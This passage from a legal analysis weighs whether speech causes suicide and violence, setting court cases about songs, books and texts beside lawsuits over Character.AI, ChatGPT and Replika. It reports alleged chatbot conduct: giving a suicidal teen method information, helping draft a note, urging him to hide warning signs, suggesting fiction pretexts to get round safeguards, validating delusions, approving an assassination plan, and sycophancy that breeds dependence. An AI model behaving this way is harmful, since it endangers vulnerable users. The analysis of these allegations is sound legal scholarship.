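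A case about the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* came closer to involving personalization. The family of a 15-year-old girl who died by suicide alleged that Netflix had used data about its viewers to steer vulnerable children toward the show. The trial judge refused to separate the algorithm from the story, because without the show's content there would have been no claim.

The family also lost on appeal, for reasons unrelated to free speech or causation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Netflix Wins Lawsuit Over 13 Reasons Why, on Statute of Limitations Grounds* reports that the parents had sued too late and that the girl's siblings had no right to sue. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the report, had filed a brief supporting Netflix that compared its recommendations to a bookseller's suggestions based on a customer's past purchases. The comparison is fair to a point. Netflix may have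 chosen the show for the girl, but it had not changed the show's content to suit her.

### People who urged someone on

Live speech to one person was not enough for liability in *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). A coal operator in Pennsylvania taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The state's supreme court held that the operator was not liable, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for himself whether to act on what he hears. Tone offers the case as a model for much of what chatbots write, which it treats as advice from a stranger.

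The court did not treat the visitor as suicidal, young or ill, and he could see the water. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for competent adults who face an obvious danger, but a poor one for people whose ability to decide is in doubt.

*Commonwealth v. Carter*, the Massachusetts case that Binder and Chiesa describe, concerned the suicide of Conrad Roy in July 2014. Roy was 18 and had a history of depression and at least one earlier attempt. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17. They rarely met in person, and she had pressed him by text message for days to carry out his plan. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. Carter told him by phone to go back, and then did not call for help or tell him to stop.

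The judge who tried Carter in 2017 found her guilty of involuntary manslaughter, but not for the text messages alone. Roy had researched and prepared his suicide himself, and the judge treated those steps as his own. Usually the question is whether a person's decision to die breaks the chain of causes that began with someone else's words. Here the judge reasoned that Roy broke the chain he had started himself when he broke off the attempt, and that Carter's instruction to go back began a new one.

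The state's highest court agreed when it allowed the charge in 2016 and again when it upheld the conviction in 2019. It held there was enough evidence that Carter's pressure had overcome Roy's will and that he would not have resumed the attempt without her. In 2016 it also gave weight to her "virtual presence" during the attempt, though she was miles away. It rejected her free-speech defense because she committed manslaughter through her words. The court distinguished her conduct from comforting or supporting a mature adult with a terminal illness who has decided to die.

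The timing makes this unusually strong evidence of causation, because Roy had stopped, which gave the judge some indication of what he might have done if she had said something else or nothing. But no recording of the call exists. The evidence of what she told him came mainly from a message she sent to a friend about two months later, and her lawyers argued that this was too little to support a conviction.

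In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a court treated encouragement much more cautiously. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman. He befriended people who were thinking of suicide, urged them to die and gave them information about how to do it. A judge convicted him under a law that punished anyone who intentionally advised, encouraged or assisted a suicide, over the deaths of a 32-year-old man in England and an 18-year-old woman in Canada.

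Minnesota's supreme court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide because it found that they covered too much protected speech. They could reach someone who merely expressed support for a person's choice and had no direct causal connection to the death. The state argued that the exceptions for incitement and for speech that forms part of a crime applied, but the court disagreed because suicide is not a crime. The court also found that the defendant's lies about who he was did not remove the protection.

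The court upheld the ban on assisting but limited it to words or acts that give a person what is needed for the suicide. A trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. The judge convicted him only of attempting to assist the suicide of the woman, who had not followed his instructions, and the appeals court overturned that conviction.

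The two states therefore looked for different causal contributions. Carter's words mattered in Massachusetts because they changed what Roy was willing to do, while Melchert-Dinkel's mattered in Minnesota because they gave someone the means of suicide. Carter might not have been guilty of assisting suicide under Minnesota's narrower law, but no one asked the Minnesota court whether persuasion as forceful as hers could be manslaughter.

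### Whether liability follows live, personal speech

The cases only partly support the idea that courts hold speakers more responsible as their speech becomes live and aimed at one person.

| Case | Live exchange or broadcast | Aimed at one person | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCollum (song) | No | No | Dismissed | Free speech and no duty |
| Judas Priest (song) | No | No | Band won at trial | No intent or proof of causation |
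| Winter (mushroom guide) | No | No | Publisher won | No duty, and ideas are not products |
| Rice (murder manual) | No | No | Allowed to go to trial, then settled | Intent to assist a crime |
| Weirum (radio contest) | Yes | No | Station liable | Foreseeable danger to others |
| Yania (taunting) | Yes | Yes | Dismissed | Competent adult, so no duty |
| Melchert-Dinkel (online messages) | Yes | Yes | Guilty of assisting one suicide | Instructions that enabled it |
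| Carter (texts and calls) | Yes | Yes | Guilty of manslaughter | Pressure that overcame his will |

*Rice* and *Yania* are the exceptions to the pattern. In *Rice*, the publisher of a fixed book had to face a trial, while in *Yania*, a man who goaded someone face to face did not. *Weirum* supports half of the pattern, because the broadcast was live but went out to all listeners.

Two other facts fit the results better. One is whether the speaker intended the harm or had specific reason to expect it. Paladin conceded that it meant to help murderers, KHJ's disc jockey had seen cars chasing him, and Carter knew that Roy was in the middle of an attempt. Osbourne knew only that some of his listeners were troubled. The other is whether the person who died had freely accepted the danger. The victims in *Rice* and *Weirum* had not, and the Massachusetts courts found that Roy's will had given way.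 The Pennsylvania court, by contrast, presumed that the visitor who drowned had chosen to jump.

Live, one-on-one conversation let Carter learn that Roy was wavering and press him at that moment, neither of which a recorded speaker can do. But on this reading, live conversation matters only because of what the speaker learns and does through it. Hart and Honoré's view that a free and informed decision breaks the causal chain fits *Yania* better than *Carter*, where the defendant gave Roy a reason to act but did not physically force him.

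Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when they span several states and six decades and include both criminal and civil cases. The people who spoke to one person could also understand what that person told them and intend what followed. Carter and Osbourne differ in the speaker's knowledge and purpose as well as the medium, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of responsiveness.

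Free-speech law also distorts the pattern. It gives the strongest protection to works published for everyone, because a rule that made songs safe for the most fragile listener would restrict what everyone else could hear. A private instruction to one person has much less public value, so less is lost when courts punish it. Judges would therefore have reason to treat a song and a phone call differently even if both had exactly the same effect on the person who died. Only one of the song cases, Judas Priest's, reached a trial about causation, and that trial was about two hidden words.

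## Court cases over chatbots

No court has yet found a chatbot company liable for a death. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a court-records review published on an app maker's website, found no such ruling up to October 25, 2026. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Apart from one detailed order in the Setzer case, the public record consists mostly of accusations, defenses and settlements with secret terms.

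### Why most of Garcia's claims survived

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that Garcia's allegations, if true, would support almost all of her legal claims. The California judge in the McCollum case had earlier ruled that the allegations there would not support a legal claim.

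In Florida, people usually have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants had plenty of warning. The founders had earlier built a chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that users might read too much meaning into such a system's words. Conway held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

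This standard is much easier to meet than the "very high degree of foreseeability" in McCollum's case, but the difference doesn't show that courts treat responsive media more strictly. The two judges applied the law of different states, and the California judge had raised the standard to protect artistic expression. Conway's reasoning about duty concerned the risk of releasing the app to the public, not anything Setzer had typed, and a court could apply the same test to a dangerous toy.

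Garcia also claimed that the company had failed to warn parents, and said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't shown any habit of monitoring his technology or reading warnings. Conway ruled that she didn't have to show this at that stage. At a trial, this claim would have required a but-for judgment about the mother as well as the boy. Garcia's account contained evidence on both sides. She and Setzer's father had acted on their worries by taking him to a therapist and confiscating his phone, but he found the phone five days later.

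Garcia also claimed that the app deceived its users. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, that some presented themselves as therapists, and that her son believed the *Game of Thrones* character was real. Conway let the claim proceed, though she noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son thought the therapist characters were licensed. It would have been hard to prove from the messages alone that he believed the *Game of Thrones* character was real, because a boy who was only role-playing might have written the same words.

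Conway rejected only Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her. She thought the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough to meet the legal standard and was directed at Garcia's son rather than at her. She let Garcia proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology and computing power for the app while knowing it was defective.

### A defect in the app or an idea expressed in it

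Garcia relied mainly on product liability. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Courts generally refuse to apply this rule to words and ideas, as they did in cases over *Mortal Kombat* and *Dungeons & Dragons*.

Conway based her answer on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea expressed in it. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

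Garcia had complained about both design and content. She alleged that the company didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, didn't let them exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters with human mannerisms. She also objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway accepted that the conversations might be what ultimately harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

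That reasoning is too broad. It would make a song's message a defect in the record player, because the song can reach a listener only if somebody has built one. The comparison with Lyft is also loose, because a screen can distract a driver whatever is on it, while Setzer's alleged injury came through what the characters wrote. A better test is whether the company could fix the supposed defect without changing what the chatbot is allowed to express. It could add an age check or a reporting button and leave the conversations as they were. The mannerisms mentioned in the complaint, such as stuttering and "Uhm", are harder to classify because a novelist might also give them to a nervous character.

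Conway's distinction makes causation harder for families to prove, because they must show that the death depended on a defect in the app and not just on the app itself. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and Setzer was 14, so an age check that enforced this rating would have let him in. Garcia would have needed to argue that a safe design required a higher minimum age or a separate version for teenagers. A reporting button would have made a difference only if someone had used it. The human mannerisms are the feature most closely connected to the attachment that Garcia blamed for her son's death, but they are also the hardest to separate from expression.

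In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict-liability claims and will have to prove that the company was careless. The families reply that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects, whether ChatGPT is called a product or a service. The label matters a great deal to who wins, but it doesn't bear on whether the chatbot's words contributed to a death.

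### Does chatbot output deserve the protection books have?

Character Technologies based its free-speech defense partly on its users' right to receive speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on that right, much as a beer seller had once challenged a drinking law on behalf of customers. She also noted that the chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

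The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in games and to people on social media, both of which courts had protected. Conway wrote that the company had not explained why words a language model strings together are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a company that leaves its decisions to such a model has made any expressive choice. Conway was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Her decision left the question open, though critics sometimes treat it as a ruling that chatbot output has no protection.

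CDT and EFF, two digital-rights organizations, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), as did the free-speech group FIRE in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE called Conway's analysis cursory and argued that she had overlooked both the expressiveness of language models and some of the people whose rights were at stake. It also warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults that last for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate.

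The groups are right that the lack of a human author is a weak reason to deny First Amendment protection. A person who asks a chatbot about a war, a religion or a politician receives ideas, and has much the same interest in receiving them as the reader of a book. If chatbot output were entirely unprotected, a state could ban output that criticizes its governor.

Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech and not a machine's predictive text, and that even if the output is speech, the protection doesn't cover outputs like those that led to her son's death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). The second reply is better because it doesn't require a court to deny that chatbots can communicate ideas. The design-defect argument also avoids that problem, at least for some remedies. A rule that a chatbot must check ages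 or suggest a break after two hours applies whatever the conversation is about, but a rule that it must stop discussing suicide with a user in crisis regulates content.

One reason to shield published works from liability is that a song can't be changed for one vulnerable listener without changing it for everyone. That reason is weaker for chatbots, which can give a vulnerable person a different answer without changing anyone else's. It still has some force, because the software often can't identify who is in danger. A company that feared lawsuits might make its chatbot avoid the subject of death altogether, which would hurt novelists, historians and bereaved people. Some liability for design seems compatible with free speech, but liability for every harmful sentence would be much harder to justify.

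The Setzer case ended without a ruling on what caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that they had 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to KEYT. The plaintiffs did not dismiss the Setzer case until October 15, 2026, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. They dismissed it "with prejudice", so they cannot bring it again. Defendants may settle because they fear a jury, legal costs or bad publicity, so the settlement is poor evidence of what caused the death. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, his comment on Conway's order, that early victories like that order might give families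 false hope.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The most detailed public dispute about causation concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

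The parents' complaint relies heavily on the chat logs. They say he began by asking ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages as possible self-harm content. The family also alleges that he once wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

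In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had told the chatbot that people around him ignored his appeals for help. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI accused the family of quoting the logs selectively.

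Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, but alone they are poor evidence of this. Of the 17% of American teenagers who seriously consider suicide, fewer than one in a thousand die by it in a given year. Raine may have been in much greater danger than most of that group, and his medical history could help to establish this. His history is also relevant to how much ChatGPT contributed to his death, even if he would have lived without it.

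The two counts of messages conflict less than they appear to, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Many of the 100 referrals could therefore be among the 1,275 mentions. Neither total shows what else those replies contained, such as whether a referral was followed by a refusal or by the information he had asked for. The timing also matters, since a hundred referrals in the autumn would be weak evidence about conversations in April.

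The breach of terms affects blame more than causation. If the chatbot's words contributed to his death, they did so whether or not he had permission to use it. A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the victim misused its product in a way it could not foresee, but OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without their parents' consent. Its complaint that he circumvented its safeguards is stronger, because a user who pretends to be writing fiction hides the danger he is in. The family replies that ChatGPT suggested this pretext, and the logs should show whether it did.

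In an amended complaint, the parents alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules before their son's death. They said OpenAI had first instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and later instructed it to keep the conversation going. A court applying the but-for test could therefore ask whether he would have died if ChatGPT had still followed the old rules. But after a refusal he might have turned to his mother, a website or nobody, and the complaint cannot establish which.

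No court has ruled on any of this. In early 2026 a California judge grouped the case with about a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The latest reported steps were procedural. In August, for example, Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

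In many of the cases, the plaintiffs will be less able to rely on the user's youth than in Raine's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the five people whose deaths were at issue in eight of the early suits, who were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. For the three adults, OpenAI can argue more easily that a free decision broke the causal chain, though illness may have impaired that decision.

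### What a transcript can prove

A chat log preserves both sides of an exchange in order. It can show that a user raised suicide before the chatbot did, that he gave his age, that he described a plan and got a certain reply seconds later, and what he wrote next. When someone dies after listening to a record, investigators may learn which record was on the turntable and how often the listener had played it, but they can't learn which lines the listener noticed or what the listener thought of them.

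The order of messages in a chat log is especially useful as evidence of causation. Approval that comes after a user announces a decision did not cause it, but a discouraging reply just before a user drops a plan to talk to his father is a plausible cause of the change. The log can also show whether the company's software had received a warning and whether the replies then changed.

One of the newer San Francisco cases involves both a book and a chatbot. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's account of the lawsuit, his conversations with ChatGPT changed after he mentioned a book he was reading about Marcus Aurelius, a Roman emperor who wrote about Stoic philosophy. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as his mentor and raised existential ideas he had not asked about. When he asked whether he should kill himself, it allegedly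 did not end the conversation or alert anyone. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

The log should show whether ChatGPT introduced those ideas unprompted. The count of 32 alone can't show that, since it doesn't separate the boy's words from the chatbot's. Nobody has a log of his reading, so a jury would have little way to know if a passage in the book affected him more than any reply did. An influence that left a record may look larger than one that left none, which is a reason for caution in comparing chatbots with books based on individual cases.

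A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot's replies. Take the family's allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam Raine from leaving a sign. For that reply to be a but-for cause of his death, he must have been going to leave the sign if ChatGPT had answered differently, and someone must then have found it and saved him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jury puts the chance of the first at 80% and the chance of the second, given the first, at 60%. The chance of both is

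0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48,

slightly less than the "more likely than not" that a civil case usually requires, although each step on its own seemed likely. The log is good evidence about the first step, because it contains his stated intention. It contains much less about the second, which depends on his family. OpenAI's point that people had ignored his earlier appeals, if true, would lower the second number.

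If the company has kept the old model, experts could feed it the conversation up to a crucial message and generate the next reply 1,000 times. That would show whether the harmful reply was typical or rare. They could repeat the test with the safeguards that the family says were missing, to see whether these would have changed the reply. The tests could show that a safer design would probably have produced a better reply, but not that the user would have lived, because no one can run a similar test on him.

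Chat logs can also mislead because users lie, leave things out and talk to people offline. Each side quotes the passages that help it, and a few lines from thousands of pages can misrepresent the rest, so a court could judge more reliably from the full log. A disturbing log does not prove by itself that a chatbot caused a death, because many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Logs are still far better evidence about one person than anything in the song cases.

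### Violence

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that First County Bank sued in state court as executor of Adams's estate, and that a suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate was filed in federal court about three weeks later. The bank's suit alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that he was a warrior with a divine purpose. The other suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

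Adams had no part in the conversations and accepted no risk, so the bank does not have to account for any choice of hers, but it does have to account for the decision of her son, Soelberg, to kill her. If ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was a threat, he was not acting on full information, and his decision does less to break the causal chain. His own estate goes further and treats him as a victim too. ChatGPT contributed less if it validated the delusion than if it created it, and dated logs could show which happened. According to the bank's complaint, OpenAI had declined to hand over the full logs. Much of what the public knows comes from videos of the chats that Soelberg posted online, so it reflects what he chose to show.

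In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

In another federal suit, the widow of a man who died in the April 2025 attack at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow filed her reply in October.

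OpenAI's claim about what it could have known depends on the chat logs. Questions that thousands of curious or worried people also ask would give little warning, while a stated target and date would give a great deal. The claim about duty concerns what the company failed to do, not what ChatGPT wrote. Since a 1976 ruling, a California therapist who learns that a patient means to harm a particular person may have to take steps to protect that person. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, and it would have to pick out real threats from vast numbers of jokes, stories and outbursts. Even if OpenAI had a duty, the widow would have to show that a warning would have reached someone who could act on it in time.

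A British court considered a defendant's chatbot messages in a criminal case, although nobody was suing the chatbot's maker. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, armed and intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it about his plan, it replied approvingly. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, starting with treatment in a psychiatric hospital.

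Chail had joined Replika only at the start of that December. Prosecutors said he had earlier applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, and the judge found that his thoughts of killing had begun before he became psychotic. These dates make it unlikely that the chatbot gave him the idea. It may still have strengthened his resolve during the several weeks in which he could have given up. The judge did not have to decide whether it had, because he was sentencing Chail, not dividing responsibility between Chail and the company.

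### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely promising safety, partly to parents. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

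These cases rely mostly on consumer-protection law and concern what OpenAI told the public. A state might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would do little to help the Raine family prove its case. But the suits could bring to light internal documents showing what OpenAI knew of the risks and when, which would bear on whether the harm in the families' cases was foreseeable. By late October, no court had ruled on any of these consumer-protection suits.
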